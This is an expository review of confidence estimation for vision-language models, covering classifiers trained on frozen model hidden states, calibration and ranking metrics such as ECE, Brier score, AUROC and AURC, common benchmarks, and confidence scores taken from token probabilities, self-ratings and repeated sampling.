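# Confidence calibration in vision-language models with classifiers trained on frozen models

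## What a confidence score for a vision-language model is

A large vision-language model (LVLM) is a language model that takes an image and text as input and answers in text. People use LVLMs to read charts, describe photographs and answer questions about medical scans. A confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely a given answer is to be correct. A method that produces these scores is called a confidence estimator. Users need the scores because an LVLM's wrong answers read just like its right ones. Asking the model how sure it is is of limited help. In *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?* (2025), Ding, Ni and Bi had three LVLMs state their own confidence and found that it was often too high.

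Another approach leaves the LVLM unchanged and trains a small classifier on the vectors the model computes while answering. This classifier, called a confidence head here and a probe in many papers, learns to predict whether the answer is correct.

### From pixels to an answer

GQA is a large collection of questions about everyday photographs. *Grounded or Guessing?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) includes a GQA question that asks whether a brown horse is to the right or to the left of the person standing on the road, and the correct answer is "left". Suppose the photograph measures 512 by 384 pixels, about the usual size in GQA, and we give it to Qwen3-VL-8B, a publicly downloadable model with about 8 billion weights.

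The image first passes through a vision encoder, a neural network that divides it into square patches and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each. Qwen3-VL-8B uses patches 16 pixels wide, so this photograph yields 32 × 24 = 768 patches, each with a vector of 1,152 numbers. The language model works with vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a small network called the projection converts the patch vectors to that size. In Qwen3-VL, the projection also merges every 2 × 2 block of patches into a single vector, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which leaves 192 vectors, called image tokens. A token is ordinarily a word or a piece of a word, which the language model first turns into a vector. Image tokens join the same sequence as the text tokens, and the language model processes both in the same way, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains for the earlier Qwen2.5-VL.

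*HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) describes the general form, in which M image tokens and N text tokens make one sequence of M + N positions that passes through the L layers of the language model. At each layer $\ell$, the model computes a new vector $h_k^{(\ell)}$, called a hidden state, for each position $k$. The horse question has around 40 text tokens, including instructions, in addition to the image tokens, so Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 36 layers, computes more than 8,000 hidden states before it writes a word.

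Those states hold different information. Within a layer, a position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. The image comes first in the sequence, so the states at the image tokens contain no information about the question. Only the state at the last token of the prompt can combine the whole image with the whole question. The model generates the first token of the answer from the final-layer state at that position, $h_{M+N}^{(L)}$. It converts the state's 4,096 numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks a likely one (here "left"), appends it to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

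This design varies between models. *Counting Circuits* (2026) compares Qwen3-VL with LLaVA-1.5, an older open model. LLaVA-1.5 passes image features to the language model once, at the input, while Qwen3-VL also adds features from several depths of the encoder to the language model's first three layers. Much of the evidence on confidence heads comes from the same five downloadable models: Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-NeXT-13B, InternVL3.5-14B, Gemma-3-27B and DeepSeek-VL2. Their hidden states range from 2,560 numbers in DeepSeek-VL2 to 5,376 in Gemma-3-27B. A head trained on one model's hidden states cannot simply be reused on another, so researchers train a separate head for each LVLM.

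### What the score is for

*Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (Khanmohammadi, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why confidence scores matter in practice. A model that is 80% accurate gets twenty answers in every hundred wrong. If all hundred have the same confidence score, the expert reviewing them cannot tell which twenty are wrong and has to check every one, which saves no work.

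Now suppose a score puts sixty of the hundred answers above some threshold, and only two of those sixty are wrong. The expert can accept those sixty with an error rate of about 3% and spend the time on the other forty, which contain eighteen of the twenty mistakes. The model is still 80% accurate, but the expert can now decide how to treat each answer individually.

A model's average accuracy also depends on the questions it is tested on. In *Grounded or Guessing?* (Khanmohammadi et al.), Qwen3-VL-8B answered 88.7% of the questions correctly on one benchmark (a standard set of questions with known answers) and 37.2% on another. A hospital or bank that uses the model on its own kind of images does not know in advance which of these figures its accuracy will be closer to.

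With a score and a threshold, a system can accept an answer, send it to a person, or decline to answer. Some systems try an automated step before involving a person. Ding and colleagues suggest looking up outside information only when confidence is low. *SEE* (2026) describes a system that returns the model's first answer if its confidence clears a threshold and otherwise zooms in and reads the image again. If the score is available before the model generates anything, the system can also decline early or route the question to a different model, which Kogilathota and colleagues propose as a way to avoid generating a bad answer.

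Whether a score is fit for such uses depends on its calibration and discrimination. If a score is calibrated, answers scored 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. Discrimination means that correct answers tend to score higher than wrong ones.

### Three ways to be wrong with confidence

An LVLM can misread the image, read it correctly but reason badly about it, or answer from language patterns without using the image. In the horse example, the model might mistake another figure for the person on the road. It might locate the horse and the person correctly but give the person's left instead of the viewer's. Or it might answer "left" regardless of the photograph, because that word often follows questions phrased like this one.

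Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, found all three when they reviewed a set of 1,000 answers by hand and sorted the wrong ones with a confidence above 0.40. Invented or misperceived visual details made up the largest group. The rest came from flawed logical shortcuts and from prior assumptions that overrode the image. (A bar of 0.40 is a generous definition of "confident".)

Misreading the image is also the most common failure in much newer and larger models. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) classified 8,573 failures by 25 models on questions that most adults find obvious. It attributed 53% to errors of perception and 41% to errors in inferring something the image implies without showing it, such as a motive or a hidden quantity. Only 5% were errors of logic. But the benchmark excludes questions that require calculation or specialist knowledge, so it gives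 models few opportunities to make reasoning errors.

Results are more mixed on harder questions. *ThinkWise* (2026) classifies errors on counting, mathematics and college-level questions before and after a new training method. Perception errors fell by 8.4%, while reasoning errors rose by 5.9% and calculation errors by 8.5%, because the remaining mistakes occurred later in the chain of reasoning. One of its categories also overlaps with the others, since a model can start from the image and then, over a long stretch of reasoning, drift toward what language habits suggest.

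When a model answers from habit, without using the image, the failure is the hardest kind to notice because the answer may well be correct. Khanmohammadi and colleagues call this visual ungroundedness and separate it from ordinary error, since the model has bypassed the image rather than misread it. Altering a familiar picture is one way to expose the habit. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five leading models of early 2025 on pictures such as an Adidas logo with four stripes and a chicken with three legs. The models scored 100% on the unaltered pictures and 17% on the altered ones, and about three quarters of their answers to the altered ones matched the familiar fact. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) found smaller drops in somewhat later models, from 78.3% to 46.7% for GPT-5 and from 70.7% to 46.6% for Claude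 Sonnet 4. Their prompts mention the usual fact before asking the question, which encourages the mistake. Vo and colleagues used neutral wording, so prompting alone cannot explain the effect.

In a blunter test, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (*Mirage*, 2026) withheld the images from six benchmarks without telling the models. Four frontier models from late 2025 kept, on average, 70–80% of their usual accuracy, though some of that must come from lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. In a separate test, frontier models confidently described images they had not been given.

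How well a model can answer without the image depends heavily on the questions. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that the image added from 1 to 77 percentage points of accuracy across ten domains. On the questions that Guo and colleagues wrote, the best model's score fell from 53.6% to 6.6% without the pictures and videos. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) tested the five downloadable models listed above on medical questions and found that replacing the image with a blank one removed 61% of the correct answers. These models therefore use the images, but they would have given many of their correct answers without them.

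Researchers can test a single answer by swapping the image for an unrelated one and checking whether the answer changes. An answer that stays the same is image-invariant. The test is crude for questions with only two possible answers, like the one about the horse, because a model that used both images would still often give the same answer by chance.

### A small classifier on a frozen model

A frozen model's weights stay fixed while another network is trained on top of it. To build a confidence head, researchers run the frozen LVLM on thousands of questions with known answers, save one or more hidden states from each run, and train a small network to predict from those states whether the LVLM's answer was correct. The heads in *Grounded or Guessing?* average 1.6 million weights, compared with billions in the LVLMs.

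This procedure does not change the LVLM. Under the same settings, the model gives the same answer to the horse question with or without the head attached. Its accuracy is unchanged, and any tests it has already passed still apply. If a system uses the head's score to withhold some answers, the remaining answers may be more accurate as a group, even though the model has not improved.

Retraining gives no such assurance. Xiao and colleagues use reinforcement learning to make the LVLM itself state better-calibrated confidence. Their smaller Qwen3-VL model's average accuracy over thirteen benchmarks rose from 51.6% to 72.7%. A gain that large means the retrained model gives different answers, so a cautious user would have to test it again from the start. Freezing the model also makes research cleaner, because when two heads score the same fixed answers, any difference in calibration or discrimination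 comes from the heads.

A confidence head can flag a wrong answer but cannot correct it. It also needs access to hidden states, which companies do not provide when they offer their models only through an online interface. Evidence about confidence heads therefore comes from open-weight models, most of them far smaller than the strongest commercial systems. This matters less for some users. Khanmohammadi and colleagues point out in *Adapt or Calibrate?* that hospitals that cannot send patient images to an outside company can run open models on their own hardware.

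### The benchmarks that recur

Seven benchmarks appear again and again in this research.

- **GQA** asks short questions about objects and their relations in everyday photographs, and is the usual training material for confidence heads.
- **POPE** asks whether a given object is in the picture, with "yes" and "no" correct equally often.
- **MMMU-Pro** contains college-level problems from 30 subjects, with four or ten answer options.
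- **SLAKE** asks about CT, MRI and X-ray images in English and Chinese.
- **PATH-VQA** asks open and yes/no questions about pathology images.
- **GMAI-MMBench** is a multiple-choice test that covers more than forty clinical tasks, from radiology to surgery.
- **MME-Finance** asks about financial charts and documents in English and Chinese, including some calculations.

The medical and financial sets are hard for the five open models. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, they correctly answer an average of 39.5% of PATH-VQA questions, 47.2% of GMAI-MMBench questions and 60.9% of SLAKE questions. On MME-Finance, Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured accuracies of 44.8% in English and 34.5% in Chinese. *Grounded or Guessing?* uses 4,549 questions from GMAI-MMBench and *Adapt or Calibrate?* uses 21,748, so their results on that benchmark are not directly comparable.

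## How confidence scores are measured

To measure a confidence estimator, researchers run it on $n$ questions with known answers. For each of the model's answers, they record the score $s_i$ and the correctness label $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Nearly all the usual measures need only these pairs. Some measure calibration and others measure discrimination, and a score can be perfectly calibrated but useless for discrimination, or the reverse.

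Suppose an LVLM answers ten questions and gets six right. Score A is 0.6 for every answer. Score B is 0.99 for each correct answer and 0.92 for each wrong one.

### Calibration

A reliability diagram groups answers into bins by score, often ten of equal width, and plots the share of correct answers in each bin against the bin's average score. If the scores are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal indicates overconfidence.

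Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{j=1}^{b} \frac{|B_j|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_j) - \text{acc}(B_j)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_j|$ is the number of answers in bin $j$, $\text{conf}(B_j)$ is their average score, and $\text{acc}(B_j)$ is the share that are correct. Under score A, all ten answers fall in one bin with an average score and accuracy of 0.6, so the ECE is 0. Under score B, all ten fall in the top bin with an average score of 0.962 and an accuracy of 0.6, so the ECE is 0.362.

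The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between score and label:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - y_i)^2$$

Score A gets 0.24 and score B about 0.339, where lower is better. Nearly all of B's total comes from the four wrong answers at 0.92. A beats B on both measures, although it provides no information about which answers are wrong.

Unlike ECE, the Brier score also gives credit for discrimination. A standard decomposition separates the two. Let $a$ be the overall accuracy, and for each distinct score value $v$ let $n_v$ be the number of answers with that value and $a_v$ their accuracy. Then

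$$\text{BS} = \sum_v \frac{n_v}{n}(v - a_v)^2 \;-\; \sum_v \frac{n_v}{n}(a_v - a)^2 \;+\; a(1-a)$$

The first sum penalizes miscalibration, and the second rewards separating right answers from wrong ones. For score A the terms are 0, 0 and 0.24. For score B they are 0.339, 0.24 and 0.24, so B's reward for separation is the largest possible, but its penalty for miscalibration is larger.

The last term depends only on the model's accuracy, so a Brier score is hard to interpret without knowing that accuracy. Qwen3-VL-8B answers about 69% of questions correctly on the mixed test set of *Grounded or Guessing?*. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.69 would produce a Brier score of about 0.215, so the 0.174 that Khanmohammadi and colleagues report for their own head is a smaller improvement than it first appears.

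### Discrimination

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the scores. Pick one correct and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the probability that the correct one has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^+ = s^-)$$

The ten answers form 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs. Under score B, the correct answer scores higher in all 24, so AUROC is 1. Under score A, all 24 are ties, so AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

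The area under the precision-recall curve (AUCPR) also depends only on how the scores rank the answers. If answers that score above a threshold are accepted, precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that are accepted. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold falls. The area is 1 for score B and 0.6 for score A.

That 0.6 is the model's accuracy. An uninformative score has an AUCPR of about $a$, so even a useless score gets a high AUCPR when the model is accurate. On the same Qwen3-VL-8B answers, Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured an AUCPR of 76.2% for P(True), a method that asks the LVLM to judge its own answer, but an AUROC of 54.6%, barely better than guessing.

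The area also changes if the aim is to find wrong answers instead of correct ones. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, computed both versions for image classifiers, using the classifier's own probability as the score. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and few errors, the area was 99.2% for finding correct answers and 43.7% for finding errors. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and far more errors, the areas were 93.4% and 66.5%. The area for errors was about 23 points higher on CIFAR-100, even though the score was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones there, with an AUROC of 85.0% compared with 90.8% on CIFAR-10.

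### Risk and coverage

People who review a model's answers want to know how many they can accept unchecked and how many errors will slip through. Coverage is the share of answers that clear the threshold, and selective risk is the error rate among them. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold falls, and the area under it (AURC) averages the risk over all coverage levels:

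$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} r_k$$

where $r_k$ is the error rate among the $k$ answers with the highest scores. Score B admits the six correct answers first, at zero risk. The risk then climbs to 1/7, 2/8, 3/9 and finally 4/10, which gives an area of 0.113. No score can do better on these ten answers, because the four wrong ones have to come in eventually.

Score A does not rank the answers. Breaking its ties at random gives an expected risk of 0.4 at every coverage, and so an area of 0.4, but in practice a user of score A can only accept all ten answers or none. *Separating Capability from Confidence* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical vision-language models, uses a version of the area that accounts for ties.

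AURC also depends on the model's accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time and gives every answer the same score has an area of 0.05, which is better than score B's 0.113 even though B's ranking is perfect. The usual correction subtracts the area that a perfect ranking would have. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives the formula for this ideal. If the model's accuracy is $a$, the best possible accuracy among accepted answers is 1 for any coverage $c$ up to $a$, and $a/c$ beyond it. The area between this ideal and the actual curve is the excess area, or E-AURC. For the ten answers, it is 0 under score B and 0.287 under score A.

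Some researchers use AUROC to avoid the problem, but Rabanser and Papernot note that a method with a higher AUROC does not always have the better curve.

### Why a score needs both properties

| Measure | Score A | Score B | Score B, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (ten bins) | 0 | 0.362 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.339 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| AUCPR | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| AURC | 0.4 | 0.113 | 0.113 |

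Score B is unusable as it stands. Someone who reads it as a probability and accepts every answer scored above 0.9 will accept all ten, including four wrong ones. But B is easy to repair, because a few labelled answers are enough for the user to see that correct answers score 0.99 and wrong ones score 0.92. The user can then replace those scores with 1 and 0 respectively, as in the last column of the table.

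Relabelling cannot fix score A, because replacing 0.6 with another number still gives every answer the same score. Distinguishing between the answers requires new information about each one.

Milder versions of score B are common. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) tested language models without images, using the probability the model gives its own answer as the score. Qwen3-4B got 54% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA right, and its scores had an AUROC of 0.829 and an ECE of 0.255. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, its scores were better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.069, but ranked answers less well, with an AUROC of 0.773.

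Researchers who train confidence heads therefore have to decide how much weight to give each property. Khanmohammadi and colleagues choose the version of a head that scores highest on validation data by the formula 0.6 × AUROC + 0.4 × (1 − ECE). They give ranking the larger weight because they consider it the main practical requirement, and they include calibration so that the score can still be read as a probability. By this formula, score A gets 0.70 and score B gets 0.855.

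### Bins and sample size

ECE depends on where the bin edges fall. Suppose a third score is 0.69 for the six correct answers and 0.61 for the four wrong ones. With ten bins, all ten answers fall in the bin from 0.6 to 0.7. The ECE is only 0.058 because the score is too low for the correct answers and too high for the wrong ones, and these errors largely cancel. With twenty bins, the two groups fall in separate bins and the ECE is 0.43. Still using ten bins, raising the six scores from 0.69 to 0.70 moves them into the next bin and increases the ECE to 0.424. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists this kind of jump among the disadvantages of ECE.

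The effect also appears in real data when scores cluster on a few values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) asked language models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, and their three most common numbers made up 78–92% of the replies. For one set of GPT-5.2 answers, the ECE was 0.082 with ten equal-width bins, 0.095 with fifteen and 0.102 with twenty. With ten bins that each held the same number of answers, it was 0.051.

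ECE is less sensitive to the number of bins on other data. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) recomputed ECE with 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins for models that label every pixel of an image. The values barely changed for most methods, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same. The order of the rating scales compared in *Rescaling confidence* also did not change with the number of bins. Comparing two heads under the same binning is therefore reasonably safe, though comparing ECE values from papers with different bins is riskier.

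Even a perfectly calibrated score has an ECE above zero on a small test set, because the accuracy in each bin fluctuates by chance. The test set of *Grounded or Guessing?* includes 60 open-ended questions from the LLaVA-in-the-Wild benchmark. If 60 answers are spread evenly over ten bins, each bin holds six. If each of those six answers has a 50% chance of being correct, the bin's observed accuracy differs from 50% by about 16 percentage points on average.

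Using more bins makes the estimate of expected calibration error (ECE) noisier, while using fewer hides real errors. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between bias and variance. Smoothing methods avoid bins but do not fully solve the problem. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no method can reliably estimate the squared form of ECE from finite data without assumptions about how accuracy varies with the confidence score.

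### Pooling models and benchmarks

Calibration errors can also cancel when answers from different models are pooled. Suppose two LVLMs each give 100 answers with a score of 0.7, and 80 of the first model's answers are correct but only 60 of the second's. Each model has an ECE of 0.1. If the 200 answers are pooled, the accuracy is 70% and the ECE is 0, even though the score is wrong for both models.

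In *Grounded or Guessing?*, Khanmohammadi and colleagues report an ECE of 5.6% for their head when they pool the answers of five LVLMs, and 7.09% when they compute ECE for each LVLM and average the results. The second figure is more relevant to a user, who will normally run one model. Pooling may not explain the whole difference, because the pooled diagram appears to use bins 0.2 wide, while the averaged figure uses bins 0.1 wide.

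Pooling benchmarks can inflate AUROC. One could score each of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers with the model's accuracy on the benchmark it came from, which is 0.887 for POPE and 0.372 for the ten-option version of MMMU-Pro. Within either benchmark, this score has an AUROC of 0.5 because every answer gets the same value. On the pooled answers, its AUROC is about 0.72 because 93% of the correct answers come from POPE and half of the wrong ones come from MMMU-Pro. A head could therefore get a respectable pooled AUROC just by recognizing the kind of question.

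Measuring each benchmark separately and averaging the results avoids this. Xie and colleagues do so for six medical datasets not used to train their heads, but their smallest dataset, with 64 questions, then counts as much as those with 1,000. Khanmohammadi and colleagues report both pooled and per-benchmark averages because GQA and POPE supply 71% of their test questions and dominate any pooled figure.

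### What the averages leave out

Users often act only on the answers with the highest confidence scores, but these have little influence on the expected calibration error (ECE) because it averages over all answers. If 5% of the answers fall in the top bin and their scores are 20 points too high, they add only 0.01 to the ECE.

Two confidence scores can also have the same AUROC but differ in how many answers a user can accept at a given error rate. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are correct. The first score ranks five wrong answers highest, then all 60 correct ones, then the other 35 wrong ones. The second ranks 50 correct answers highest, then 30 wrong, 10 correct and 10 wrong. Both have an AUROC of 0.875. A user who tolerates an error rate of up to 5% can accept 52 answers with the second score but none with the first, because the error rate among its accepted answers never falls below 7.7%.

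In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi and colleagues found a related problem with medical questions. Using only the text of the question, they recovered much of the improvement in ranking that came from retraining a head on local data, but little of the increase in the number of answers they could accept with a guaranteed error rate.

The measures so far use only scores and labels, so they also cannot show whether a score depends on the image. To test this, Xie and colleagues pair each question with a second real image that has a different correct answer, and keep the cases where the LVLM is right on the original image and wrong on the replacement. Their measure, CCG-AUC, is the share of these cases in which confidence is lower for the replacement, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence does not consistently rise or fall when the image is replaced. A stricter version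 keeps only the cases where the LVLM gives the same answer to both images, so a change in the answer cannot explain a change in the score.

### Is calibration the wrong target?

Better calibration may not help confidence scores catch mistakes. Zhu and colleagues tested popular methods for training better-calibrated image classifiers and found that most either did not improve error detection or made it worse. With one network on CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave an AUROC of 90.8% for error detection. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, gave 86.9%, and label smoothing, which trains the network toward slightly less than full certainty, gave 81.9%. Zhu and colleagues argue that these methods bring average confidence into line with accuracy but shrink the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers.

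Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Confidence Calibration for Misclassification Detection in VLMs*, go further and argue that calibration limits error detection in principle. They study models of the CLIP type, which choose a label from a fixed list by comparing the image with the text of each label. Let $f(s)$ be the accuracy of answers with score $s$, and $w(s)$ the density of answers at that score. The share of correct answers above a threshold $r$ is then

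$$\text{Prec}^+ = \frac{\int_r^1 w(s)\,f(s)\,ds}{\int_r^1 w(s)\,ds}$$

With perfect calibration, the fraction of answers with score $s$ that are correct is $f(s) = s$. The share of correct answers among those accepted by a threshold therefore equals their average score, which is 1 only if every accepted answer has a score of 1. CLIP's scores spread widely, with many in the middle of the range, so a threshold on calibrated scores still accepts some wrong answers.

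Their alternative is to aim for an S-shaped reliability curve instead of the diagonal:

$$\Psi(s) = \frac{\sigma\!\left(\frac{s-0.5}{\lambda}\right) - \sigma\!\left(\frac{-0.5}{\lambda}\right)}{\sigma\!\left(\frac{0.5}{\lambda}\right) - \sigma\!\left(\frac{-0.5}{\lambda}\right)}, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The parameter $\lambda$ sets the curve's steepness. The curve approaches the diagonal as $\lambda$ grows and becomes a step as $\lambda$ shrinks toward zero, with every correct answer scoring above 0.5 and every wrong one below. At the value Huang and colleagues recommend, 0.05, answers with a score of 0.6 should be correct 88% of the time, and those with a score of 0.8 should be correct 99.8% of the time. They prove that, for any given $w(s)$, this curve yields at least as many correct answers above a threshold greater than 0.5 as the diagonal does.

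To approach the curve, they train a network of about 20,000 weights on top of frozen CLIP. The network takes CLIP's raw label scores, its image vector and its text vector for the predicted label, and outputs a single positive number. Multiplying all the raw label scores by this number makes the model more or less confident without changing the predicted label. One part of the training loss penalizes wrong answers with high scores and correct answers with low ones, following $\Psi$. Another part sharpens the label probabilities when CLIP is right and flattens them when it is wrong.

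Average AUROC across six image datasets rose from 0.779 to 0.835 with 16 labelled training images per class. The best competing method reached 0.805. Gains ranged from half a point on bird species to 14 points on satellite images. For classes the small network had not seen in training, the average gain was only about half a point.

Most of the 5.6-point gain came from training a small network on examples of right and wrong predictions, as an ordinary confidence head does. When Huang and colleagues trained the network without the part of the loss that uses $\Psi$, it still reached an average AUROC of 0.827, so the S-shaped target accounts for less than one point of the gain.

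The theoretical argument also has a gap. It compares two reliability curves with the same distribution of scores $w(s)$, but a score that follows the S-shaped curve already separates right answers from wrong ones better than a calibrated score with that distribution. Replacing every value $s$ of the S-shaped score with $\Psi(s)$ makes it perfectly calibrated. Because $\Psi$ always increases, the answers stay in the same order, and a user can accept exactly the same answers as before. Only the distribution changes, since answers that scored 0.8 now score 0.998. Calibration therefore does not limit how well a score can detect errors, as the relabelled score B shows, but it does not guarantee any error detection either, as score A shows.

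Rabanser and Papernot similarly conclude that relabelling the scores without changing their order leaves the accepted answers unchanged at every coverage. Their experiments on CIFAR-100 fit this. Temperature scaling, which divides all of a classifier's raw label scores by one constant, improved ECE but left the excess area almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks improved both. Rabanser and Papernot say learned correctness heads can also improve the ranking of the scores. Relabelling does harm when it is so coarse that many different scores become tied.

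The damage to error detection that Zhu and colleagues measured came from retraining the classifiers, which changes the answers as well as the scores. *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection* (2023) warns that comparing error detectors on different models mixes the detector's quality with the model's error rate. Heads trained on a frozen LVLM avoid this problem because they leave the model's answers unchanged. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) disputes the general conclusion that calibration harms error detection and argues that suitable calibration methods can help in some tasks.

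Calibrated scores also make decisions easier. If missing an error is twenty times as bad as having to review an answer, a user should accept an answer only when its chance of being correct exceeds 95%. The threshold is then 0.95 for a calibrated score but about 0.65 for a score that follows the S-shaped curve at $\lambda = 0.05$, and the user has to know the curve to work out the second number.

Multicalibration is a stricter form of calibration that does require good ranking. The score must be calibrated within many subgroups of questions as well as overall. Rabanser and Papernot draw on a result that a model strongly satisfies this condition only when no additional predictor can find its mistakes better than its own confidence does. Score A fails if the model's accuracy on any of these subgroups is not 60%.

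## Confidence taken from the model's outputs

The confidence scores that take the least computation use the token probabilities and text that an LVLM already produces when it answers. These scores need no access to hidden states, so some of them also work on commercial models that are available only through an online interface. They are also the baselines that a confidence head has to outperform.

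### Probabilities of the answer tokens

The probabilities from which an LVLM picks each token come from raw scores called logits, one for every token in its vocabulary. In a multiple-choice question with $K$ options, only $K$ of these tokens matter, one for each option label. Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, keep the values $z_k$ for those tokens and rescale their probabilities to sum to 1:

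$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The confidence score is the largest $p_k$. If the model gives "left" a probability of 0.9 and "right" 0.1 in the horse question, it answers "left" with a confidence of 0.9.

Two other scores use more of the distribution. The entropy, $H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, is zero when one option has all the probability and largest when all options are equally likely. The margin is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely options. With only two options, all three scores put the answers in the same order, but with more options they can disagree. Suppose the probabilities are 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05 for one question and 0.45, 0.19, 0.18 and 0.18 for another, so the top probability is the same. The first question has lower entropy (1.02 against 1.29), which suggests more certainty, but a smaller margin (0 against 0.26), which suggests less.

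Answers in free text usually run to several tokens. A common score for them is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$\text{conf}(s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(s_t \mid s_{<t}, x)\right)$$

Here $s_1, \dots, s_T$ are the answer's tokens and $x$ is the image and question. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give a score of 0.71. Using the mean keeps long answers from scoring low just because they are long.

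The probability a model gives an answer reflects the choice of words as well as the choice of answer. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "left ventricle" and "the left ventricular region", which are the same answer but split the model's probability between them. For yes/no questions, the researchers can add up the probabilities of "yes", "Yes" and "YES", but nobody can list every wording of an open answer.

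### Asking the model about its answer

P(True) avoids the problem of wording with a second question. The model receives the image, the original question and its own answer, and is asked whether the answer is true. The score is the probability of the single token "True", however long the answer was.

P(True) ranks answers poorly. Xiao and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-VL-30B and measured an AUROC of 0.569 and an ECE of 0.388. The model answered 65.2% of their questions correctly, so giving every answer a confidence of 1 would have produced a lower ECE, 0.348.

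A simpler method is to have the model write a confidence from 0 to 100 next to its answer. This works with any model that returns text. Byun and colleagues tried six versions of the request:

- a plain request for a number;
- the same request, with step-by-step reasoning before the answer;
- a separate follow-up question about confidence;
- a warning that confident mistakes will be penalized;
- a request for the three best answers, with a probability for each;
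- a request for a phrase such as "very likely", which the researchers convert to a number.

Asking for three answers was the only method that consistently improved calibration, and the improvement was small. On open questions, it reduced the average ECE of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from 0.419 to 0.356.

Self-ratings also cluster near the top of the scale. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) cites earlier tests of language models in which most ratings fell between 80 and 100, so ties between answers are common.

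### Asking more than once

An LVLM usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Agreement among repeated samples turns this variation into a score. The model answers $N$ times, and the confidence is the share of samples that match the most common answer $\hat a$:

$$c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat a]$$

If the model answers "left" sixteen times out of twenty, its confidence is 0.8. For open questions, Byun and colleagues first use a small language model to group answers that mean the same thing.

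Averaging over paraphrases instead varies the wording of the question. One could ask whether the horse is to the left or right of the person, then on which side of the person the horse stands, and so on, and average the probability of "left" over all the wordings. Probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.55 give an average of 0.80. The low third value shows that the answer depends partly on the wording, which one could not detect by asking a single question.

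Both methods multiply the computation required. Byun and colleagues found that agreement needs at least ten samples to be reliable. Twenty yes/no answers take only about 58 tokens in total, fewer than the 92 in a single reply that lists three candidates with probabilities. But if the model reasons before answering, ten samples take more than 1,400 tokens.

Agreement between a model's repeated answers was better calibrated overall than self-rating in the tests. But agreement measures consistency, so a model that misreads a photograph the same way every time will have perfect agreement on a wrong answer.

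### How these scores fail

In the extreme case, the score is nearly the same for every answer. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Erol (2026) ran a compressed version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,000 questions from VQAv2, a large set of questions about everyday photographs. The geometric mean of the token probabilities averaged 0.999, and every answer fell in the top bin, so a threshold of 0.9 would not have filtered out any answers. Only 55.6% of the answers were correct, which gave an ECE of 0.443.

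The paper gives no AUROC for these scores, so it does not fully support Erol's conclusion that the score carries no information for deciding which answers to accept. A difference between 0.9999 and 0.998 could still help to rank answers. The setup also tends to raise the scores, because VQAv2 answers are often a single word and the model stores its weights in only 4 bits each. The grading was loose, since an answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer or formed part of it.

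The same model's probabilities can be very informative on other questions. Dang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MMBench, a general multiple-choice benchmark, and its option probabilities had an ECE of 0.044 and an AUROC of 0.904. On the harder MMMU-Pro, the ECE rose to 0.355 and the AUROC fell to 0.567. The AUROC of the model's self-ratings moved the other way, from 0.459 on MMBench, which is worse than guessing, to 0.720 on MMMU-Pro. A user therefore needs labelled questions of the relevant kind to tell which score to trust.

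Overconfidence persists in larger models. Byun and colleagues measured agreement among twenty samples for eight models from three families, using 2,012 questions about medical images, and found that every model was overconfident.

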